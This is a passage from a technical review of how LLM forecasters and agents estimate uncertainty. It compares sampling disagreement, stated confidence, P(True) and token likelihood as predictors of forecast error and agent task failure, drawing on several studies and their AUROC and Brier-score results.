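| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.137 |

In the test set, 83% of the events did not happen, so a constant forecast of 17% would have scored about 0.141, better than every uncorrected forecast in the table. The average human forecast scored 0.061.

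The plots don't show whether spread helps predict error once the mean forecast is known. A mean near 50% has a poor expected Brier score even when it equals the true probability, and it also leaves the most room for spread. Spread could therefore track error only because it tends to be larger when the mean is near 50%. The same applies to the calibrator's variance, which for a single Beta distribution is p̄(1 − p̄) divided by a measure of how concentrated the distribution is. This might also explain why sample variance stopped separating better forecasts from worse ones at high uncertainty. When the mean is close to 50%, the Brier score is close to 0.25 whatever the outcome, so it can't rise much as spread increases.

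*When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), a study of market-return forecasts, similarly argues that researchers should test spread against ordinary, observable risk before interpreting it as a sign of the model's confidence.

### Ten runs of the same forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents independently search the news and each return a probability for the same question. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the Brier score of the averaged forecast fell sharply as the number of forecasts rose from one to five, but only modestly from five to fifteen.

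Statistical theory predicts that pattern. If independent samples have variance v, the average of n samples has an expected score v/n above the best that averaging can reach. Averaging five samples therefore captures 80% of the possible gain over a single sample, ten captures 90% and fifteen captures 93%.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, a single random forecast scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140. By the identity, the difference of 0.0042 is roughly the average variance of the ten forecasts, so a forecast typically differed from their mean by 6 or 7 percentage points.

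The overall scores of single runs also varied widely, even when averaged over all 1,610 market questions. On ForecastBench, the single-forecast baseline scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another. Studies that forecast each question only once therefore understate the uncertainty in their results.

Averaging can't remove an error that every forecast shares. Alur and colleagues found that their agents hedged, for example by answering 0.6 when the evidence supported 0.85. A fixed formula that pushes probabilities away from 0.5 improved the mean forecast's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had produced. Dai, Teehan and colleagues found the opposite bias, overconfidence, in the models they tested, so a correction that helps one system could harm another.

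Disagreement also helped guide further research. A supervisor model read the agents' reasoning, identified where they disagreed, and searched for facts that would settle those disagreements, such as the correct base rate. The system replaced the mean with the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor was highly confident in the change. This scored 0.1125, slightly better than the mean. A supervisor that combined the forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, worse than the mean. Alur and colleagues found that models used this way gave too much weight to outliers.

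### Where the spread comes from

Forecasts can differ because of random decoding, different models, different evidence, or different readings of the question.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of random decoding by giving GPT-OSS-120B the same news summaries each time and drawing five forecasts for each of 965 questions. The median of the five scored 0.1788, while single forecasts averaged 0.1861 (lower is better). After training that rewarded good Brier scores, the figures were 0.1610 and 0.1648, so the gain from combining samples had roughly halved. Training therefore made the forecasts more accurate and reduced the disagreement that combining them could correct.

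In some settings, random decoding adds very little variation. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) drew three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and attributed about 96% of the variance to differences between the responses, with about 4% coming from repeated calls for the same response.

Using different models often doesn't increase the spread among forecasts. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models from different companies forecast the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging the seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047. This version of the score adds the squared errors for all three outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, so the table also gives each gain as a percentage.

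| Forecasts combined | Average single score | Combined score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, five samples | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B after training, five samples | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 2.3% |
| AIA Forecaster, ten agents | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 3.6% |
| Football, seven models | 0.524 | 0.519 | 0.9% |

Forecasters can agree closely and still be accurate. With web access, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497 two hours before kickoff, and bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. If the bookmakers are near the limit of what anyone can predict, most of the remaining error is due to chance, and good forecasters should agree.

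Predictions can agree and still be wrong. Before the tournament, Schröder and colleagues collected 28 predictions of each group's winner, using every combination of model, web access and prompt. Of all the predictions, 91.1% were right, but all 28 for Group K chose Portugal, and Colombia won the group.

Errors can also be correlated without any shared mistake. If one forecaster always answers 20% and another always answers 30%, their squared errors are perfectly correlated, because both depend only on whether the event happens. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) found that the squared errors of six models had an average correlation of 0.62 on events after the training cutoff used in the study, and 0.75 among the four Claude models. Li, Li and Cong suggest that the models converge on similar hedged forecasts.

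Some combinations of models still help. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also found that leading models' forecasts were highly correlated, but the best way to use five samples was to divide them among four models, including one fine-tuned for the task.

When each agent runs its own search, forecasts can differ because the agents found different evidence. Suppose three samples based on one article give 15%, 20% and 25%, and three based on another give 55%, 60% and 65%. The variance within each group is 0.0017, and the variance between the two group means is 0.04. Nearly all the spread comes from the choice of article, so the agent should read both articles before it draws more samples.

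Search doesn't always increase spread, though. In the football study, web access improved the Brier score by 0.023, about five times the gain from averaging the models. But the different models' forecasts remained about as similar as before, probably because their searches returned much the same news.

Samples can also disagree because some overlook the question's resolution rule, which states what counts as a yes. One of Turtel and colleagues' questions asks whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire agreement by a certain date. The rule excludes informal understandings and unilateral pauses. Suppose a model would give a signed agreement a 5% chance and any pause in fighting a 25% chance. If half the samples overlook the rule and forecast any pause instead, the mean is 15%, which isn't the model's estimate for either event.

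*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt for detecting such problems by checking whether the key terms, the date and the source that settles the question are clear. But even a clear rule doesn't prevent every dispute. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that models couldn't reliably predict from the rule's text which Polymarket events people would dispute, because disputes also depend on how events unfold.

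Software can separate these sources by extending the earlier test for unclear prompts so that it changes the model, the evidence, or the interpretation of the question, one at a time. The prompt has to state the interpretation because, as *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* points out, an ambiguous prompt can increase the variation that seems to come from decoding.

### What one resolved event can show

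A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Portugal's failure to win its group doesn't show that the models overrated the team, because a favorite with a 60% chance of winning its group fails four times in ten.

Errors in forecast probabilities show up only across many questions. If events forecast at 30% really happen 40% of the time, about 40 out of 100 would occur, give or take five, so 100 questions are just enough to tell 40% from 30%. Detecting a five-point gap takes about four times as many.

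The same limit applies to real comparisons. On 64 live markets, Alur and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between AIA Forecaster's score of 0.1002 and the market price's 0.1111. With about 1,500 questions, Li, Li and Cong detected a difference of 0.009 between two versions of Claude Opus, but the 95% interval ran from 0.001 to 0.017.

The number of outcomes matters more than the number of forecasts. The football study's main evaluation contains 8,736 forecasts of only 104 matches. Alur and colleagues' 1,610 questions cover 322 markets at five dates each, so the five questions about a market share one outcome. Turtel and colleagues handle repeated samples properly by keeping all five forecasts of a question together when they estimate the uncertainty of their results.

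The questions also have to resolve after the model's training data ends, and searches must not reveal the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the intended cutoff date. Such leaks could make spread seem a more reliable warning than it is, because samples will agree and be right when the outcome is in the search results used for all of them.

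Mixing topics can also make spread look like a better sign of error than it is. In Li, Li and Cong's test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather questions and 0.205 on sport (lower is better). If its forecasts also varied more on sport, spread would seem to predict error even if it didn't help identify the worse sports forecasts. Li, Li and Cong compare every model with a constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened, which scored about 0.216. The four Claude models beat it by only 0.024 to 0.033.

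To test spread directly, researchers could group questions on the same topic with similar mean forecasts, say between 20% and 30%, split each group into high-spread and low-spread halves, and compare how often the events happened. If 25% of the events happened in both halves, spread would add no information beyond the mean. High spread would be a warning that the mean is unreliable if, for example, 25% happened in the low-spread half and 45% in the high-spread half.

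### Disagreement among human forecasters

Economists have long asked whether disagreement among people measures uncertainty. *When AI Advisors Agree* cites work by Lahiri and Sheng showing that disagreement misses some of the uncertainty from future shocks that would affect every forecaster at once. For example, ten economists may agree on next year's inflation and all be wrong if a war unexpectedly breaks out. The paper also cites Glas's finding that the link between disagreement and uncertainty depends on the setting and on how researchers measure each.

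In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, however, Ren and Wang (2025) cite evidence that economic shocks increase both the disagreement among forecasters and the error of their forecasts, because experts interpret unexpected events differently. They measure disagreement among experts surveyed by the European Central Bank as the standard deviation of their forecasts.

In Dai, Teehan and colleagues' plots, variation in human forecasts also tracked error consistently. However, about three quarters of their test questions came from Polymarket, and for those the researchers measured how much the market price moved over time rather than how much individual people disagreed.

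*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites studies in which seeing each other's predictions made people's opinions less diverse and their combined forecast less accurate. A model's samples are generated independently of each other, but the same training shapes all of them. Combining forecasts from different models may work better. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* describes an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, but the study had only 31 questions and could easily have missed a real difference.

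## Comparison with stated confidence and token likelihood

Drawing ten samples takes ten model calls. Software can get a warning score with less computation by asking the model for its confidence or by reading the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Almost all studies that compare these scores with sampling test whether an agent's whole task succeeds, so they are only indirect evidence about outcome predictions.

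### How the cheaper scores work

Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model writes to express how sure it is of its answer. Bouchard and Chauhan prompt the model to judge whether an agent completed its task, answer Yes or No, and give the probability that this guess is right. "Yes, 0.8" counts as a confidence of 0.8 that the agent completed the task, and "No, 0.8" counts as 0.2. The method works with any service that returns text. It takes one short extra call, or none if the model states its confidence in the same reply as the answer.

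P(True) uses a similar question but allows only the replies "True" and "False". The score is the probability the model gives to "True". The service has to report token probabilities, because the model may reply "True" whether that probability is 0.55 or 0.99.

Token likelihood needs no further question. For an answer of L tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_L, sequence probability and its length-normalized version are

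SP = Π_j p_j

LNSP = (Π_j p_j)^(1/L)

If every token has a probability of 0.9, SP is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for twenty, but LNSP is 0.9 for both. Normalization can also hide uncertainty about the one word that matters. If the word "inside" has a probability of 0.5 in a twenty-token prediction about mv, and the other nineteen tokens are certain, SP is 0.5 but LNSP is 0.97.

Neither version adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same outcome. If a model could express "inside" in six ways, each with a probability of 0.1, the sequence probability of any one wording would be 0.1, although the outcome's probability is 0.6. This matters more for long answers. On the scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect) that Vashurin and colleagues use, sequence probability scored 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy. For outputs of more than 210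 characters, it scored 0.26, compared with 0.44 for semantic entropy.

Token probabilities can reveal an alternative that sampling misses. If a model gives "fails" a 5% probability at the token where its possible predictions diverge, software can read that figure directly, but ten sampled answers will usually include no prediction of failure.

A different advantage of self-assessment is that the model can check a finished answer against the prompt. All ten samples might predict that a folder will end up inside "archive" although the prompt's listing shows that "archive" is an ordinary file. Rereading the prompt may reveal the error. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced stated confidence by altering models' internal activations. The models computed their confidence while answering, stored it just after the answer, and retrieved it when asked.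 The stored information explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so stated confidence seems to reflect more than the answer's fluency.

But when a model checks its own answer, any false information it has learned can also distort the check. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication and can change with the wording of the prompt. The confidence that small models state is often unusable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

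### Bouchard and Chauhan's comparison

Bouchard and Chauhan tested all these scores on the same runs. Their agents worked on 200 multi-turn tool-use tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and on simulated customer service for a shop (114 tasks), an airline (50) and a telecom company (114). The models were GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3, which makes 20 combinations of model and task set. Each model attempted every task once at a temperature of 0 and three more times at 0.7. They then measured how well each score predicted whether the run at temperature 0 succeeded.

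The token-likelihood measure used the probabilities of the tokens in each action. A run's score was the value for its first turn, the value for its last turn, or the mean or minimum over all turns. The agents wrote their actions as ordinary text because many services don't report token probabilities for calls that a model makes through a built-in tool interface.

Action consistency compares the kinds of action two runs took. One version divides the number of kinds found in both runs by the number found in either. If one run looks up an order, issues a refund and sends a message, and another only looks up the order and sends a message, the score is 2/3. The measure ignores each action's arguments, so two runs that refund different orders can get a perfect score.

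Judged equivalence avoids this problem by having a separate model, Gemini Flash-Lite, read the transcripts of two runs and judge whether they reached the same net outcome. Extra lookups, different wording and changes that the agent later reversed don't count as differences. The judge doesn't see the hidden task instructions or learn whether either run succeeded. The score is the share of the three sampled runs that the judge considers equivalent to the original.

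Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge on 1,365 pairs of runs from the shop and the airline. They counted two runs as equivalent if both left the database in the correct state, and as different if only one did. When the judge labeled two runs equivalent, it was right 88% of the time (precision), and it identified 93% of the equivalent pairs (recall). They left out pairs in which both runs failed, because the database check couldn't show whether the two failures were the same. The figures therefore don't measure how well the judge recognizes a repeated failure, the case in which agreement is misleading.

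The table shows how much computation each family of scores needs for one task. The AUROC columns are based on the family's best-performing score in each combination of model and task set, and show the average and highest AUROC across those combinations.

| Family | Extra runs | Extra calls | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action consistency | 3 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Self-assessment | 0 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
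| Judged equivalence | 3 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |
| Token likelihood | 0 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Agreement of final messages | 3 | 6, to a small entailment model | 0.603 | 0.832 |

Choosing the best score after seeing the results favors families with many scores, and token likelihood had by far the most. When the same score was used for all 15 customer-service combinations, the best token-likelihood score averaged 0.53, while judged equivalence averaged 0.68. The published figures for P(True) average 0.59 on the same combinations. P(True) did much better on BFCL, scoring between 0.75 and 0.85 with every model.

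A score that only counts turns, and treats longer runs as more likely to fail, averages about 0.66 on the customer-service tasks. This is almost as good as judged equivalence and requires no sampling, though the count isn't final until the run ends. The study didn't test how much agreement adds once run length is known.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Of the 240 token-likelihood results, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, which means that token likelihood tended to indicate more certainty for failures than for successes. Many of these could be due to chance, since only 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5, but 15 of those 21 were on telecom tasks.

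Run length may explain part of the reversal. A longer run has more chances to include an improbable action, so its minimum over turns tends to be lower. With GPT-4o mini on shop tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones (15.7 turns versus 11.1), and the minimum length-normalized probability had an AUROC of 0.72. On telecom tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter (14.1 turns versus 16.1), and the same score had an AUROC of 0.24.

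Agreement between runs can also be higher for failures than for successes. Judged equivalence fell to 0.34 for GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks, where only 11% of the original runs succeeded. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that the judge was mostly comparing failures with other failures. Across the customer-service tasks, it rated 95% of pairs of successes as equivalent, 40% of pairs of failures, and 22% of mixed pairs. If an agent rarely succeeds, a successful run will mostly be compared with failures and score around 0.22, while a typical failure will score around 0.40.

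Self-assessment went wrong in different places:

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Judged equivalence | P(True) | Minimum LNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, telecom | 11% | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini, shop | 37% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 74% | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, airline | 20% | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The telecom row has only 12 successes, and the airline rows have 13 failures and 10 successes, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, a developer couldn't have known in advance whether to trust agreement or P(True) on a new task. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend testing a score on each model and domain before using it.

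All these scores describe finished runs. Bouchard and Chauhan tested a signal closer to what a gate would use. They kept GPT-4o mini's airline transcripts fixed and resampled only the next action, five times at each of 647 decisions. Agreement on the action, averaged over a run, predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.59. This is weak evidence either way because there were only 12 successes among the 50 tasks. In addition, agreement measures the agent's stability, and the software never carried out the resampled actions to see their effects.

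### Stated confidence against the step number

A simple baseline can show whether an agent's stated confidence contains useful information. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared the answers with the predictions of a logistic regression whose only input was the number of steps the agent had taken.

| Model and tasks | Stated confidence, AUROC | Step number, AUROC |
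|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The small difference on HotpotQA was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, stated confidence ranked runs clearly better than the step number, which scored 0.495. But Gemini was overconfident at every step.

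The step number works well in ALFWorld because successful runs end early and failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit. The agents didn't lower their confidence enough as they approached that limit. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten.

These AUROCs pool steps from every stage of a run, which favors the baseline. The baseline gives all runs the same score at step 20, so it can't identify which of them are likely to fail. An agent deciding at step 20 whether to continue would need a comparison among runs at the same step.

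Lin and colleagues also used a planner that knows the game to find the first mistake in each ALFWorld run. At that step, both models' stated confidence in the action averaged more than 0.84. This is more worrying for a gate than a poor forecast of the whole task, because confidence was high when a warning would have been most useful.

### Why studies rank the scores differently

Mehta found that agreement between runs predicted whether the majority answer was wrong clearly better than stated confidence did. Agents answered 100 HotpotQA questions five times each and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every run. The table gives the AUROCs.

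| Model | Agreement | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 | 0.701 |

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, found the opposite ranking for existing methods. They ran three models ten times on each task in ALFWorld, in WebShop and in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through code. Stated confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.729 for the best existing agreement score. Counting distinct action sequences, one of the signals Mehta used, averaged only 0.632 and was close to chance in AppWorld.

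Part of the problem was that the earlier scores compared actions by step number. If one agent looks around before going to the countertop and another goes straight there, their third actions respond to different situations. Ma and colleagues' method instead compares the actions that different runs took from the same state. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five went directly to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 20 matched, so agreement at that state was 0.44. Later, all ten runs reached another countertop and took the same action. Combining agreement over the whole run raised the average AUROC to 0.811.

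The choice of agreement score therefore explains some of the conflict. The studies also asked about confidence in different ways. Mehta asked for a rating out of 100, whereas Ma and colleagues and Bouchard and Chauhan asked for a verdict with a probability. Lin and colleagues asked during the run, before much of the evidence about success was available.

How well P(True) works depends partly on the model. Vashurin and colleagues found it mostly no better than random for base models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, and they cite earlier work in which it succeeded with much larger models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because with Qwen2.5-7B, P(True) scored 0.82 on BFCL and 0.23 on airline tasks.

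The studies also differ in what they predict. Bouchard and Chauhan predict whether a particular run succeeds, Mehta predicts whether the majority answer is right, and Ma and colleagues predict whether at least half of ten runs succeed. If an agent completes a task in six runs out of ten, Ma and colleagues would label the task a success, but any given run has a 40% chance of failing. Agreement describes how an agent generally behaves on a task, so it is better suited to the targets that cover several runs. In self-assessment, the model reads one transcript and can notice a mistake in that run.

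Finally, what agreement indicates depends on how often the agent fails. An agent that usually succeeds will mostly agree with itself on successes, but one that nearly always fails will often agree with itself on failures, as GPT-4o mini did on telecom tasks. AUROC doesn't change, though, if a test only adds more failures of the same kind.

### Combining scores

Combining stated confidence with agreement did not catch more errors in Mehta's test, even though the two signals had little correlation and so might have missed different errors. Mehta concludes that agreement already contains the useful information in stated confidence. Another explanation is that stated confidence was so close to guessing that it had almost nothing to add. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) states that self-verification is worthwhile only if it improves on signals already available from the model's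 output distribution.

Results are more encouraging on question answering, where Staliūnaitė and colleagues predicted errors better with six scores combined than with semantic entropy alone. One of the six, CoCoA, multiplies a score from the main answer's token probabilities by the answer's average dissimilarity to the other samples. If all the samples have the same meaning, the dissimilarity is zero and so is the product, whatever the token probabilities are. CoCoA therefore can't flag a unanimous error, though a trained combination that adds signals instead of multiplying them could.

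*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines voting with stated confidence. The method samples several answers, takes the most common one, and averages the confidence stated in the samples that support it. This average ignores the size of the majority, so two votes out of four would score the same as four out of four if their average stated confidence were equal.

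The paper also reads stated confidence more finely by using the probabilities of the first digit after "0.":

c = Σ_d P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write 5 or 9 as the first digit after the decimal point. A single reply would start with "0.5" or "0.9", but the formula gives 0.75 every time. After training meant to improve the models' confidence, this version's AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.877 on questions like those used in training.

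### Predicting disagreement without sampling

Another way to reduce computation is to sample many answers during training and teach a small model to predict how much they will vary. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions and converted them to embeddings. Their small network uses the language model's internal state at the end of a question to predict the distribution of the answers' embeddings before the language model starts to answer.

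They measure the spread of the predicted distribution q by its Rényi entropy of order 2:

H₂ = −log ∫ q(z)² dz

The version for clusters replaces the integral with the chance that two random samples fall in the same cluster. For the 6-3-1 split, that chance is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, which gives 1.12 bits, compared with 1.30 bits for ordinary entropy. Phillips and colleagues chose this measure because they can calculate it exactly for the type of distribution their network predicts.

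The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged across the models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The MMLU questions had no answer options.

| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | Needed for a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 | 32 samples and comparisons |
| Spread of sampled embeddings | 0.699 | 0.647 | 32 samples |
| Network that predicts the embeddings | 0.708 | 0.623 | One pass |
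| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.628 | One pass |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.771 | 0.679 | One pass |

The network did about as well as the sampled spread it learned to imitate, but worse than semantic entropy. The probe trained on right and wrong answers was the best one-pass method on both sets. This is useful for outcome predictions because correct answers can easily be obtained from a terminal or database. A probe trained on real outcomes could also learn to recognize situations where the model is consistently wrong, while one trained only on the spread of samples would learn to classify them as safe.

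Training a model to state how much its sampled answers agree is harder. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a planned test of this idea failed on Gemma 3 4B, and that the method worked only after a change made following that test.

### Scores for predicted outcomes

Sampling outcome predictions should cost less than sampling complete runs. In Bouchard and Chauhan's study, each sample was another complete run with its own tool calls. Mehta puts the cost of three HotpotQA runs at $0.03 to $0.15 per question. Ten predictions of what one command will do require no actions, and each can be a sentence long.

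Few studies check these scores against outcomes. For real-world events, Dai, Teehan and colleagues found that sample variance was more informative than stated confidence, but that a trained calibrator was better than both. *Dual-Frontier* instead checks its confidence gate against whether the tool call is right.

The most direct evidence is for token likelihood. Ko and colleagues found that their world model was right more often when its first output token had a higher probability, but they didn't compare this probability with sampling disagreement or stated confidence.

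Their format avoids the main weakness of token likelihood, which is that it depends on wording. The first token stands for a type of outcome, so its probability serves as the probability of a whole cluster, however the model words the rest.

The same format would suit the mv command. The prompt could assign a letter to each outcome and ask for the letter first. If the model gave "inside" 0.6, "renamed" 0.3 and "fails" 0.1, software could compute the entropy of 1.30 bits from a single call. A failure would be visible even if its probability were only 1%. The software should vary the order of the outcomes between calls, as with any list of options.

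The shortcut probably works less well for models that reason in writing before they answer. By the time such a model writes the answer letter, its reasoning may already point to one outcome, and the letter's probability will be close to 1. Another chain of reasoning might have led to a different letter, so the software would still have to sample several chains to check for disagreement.
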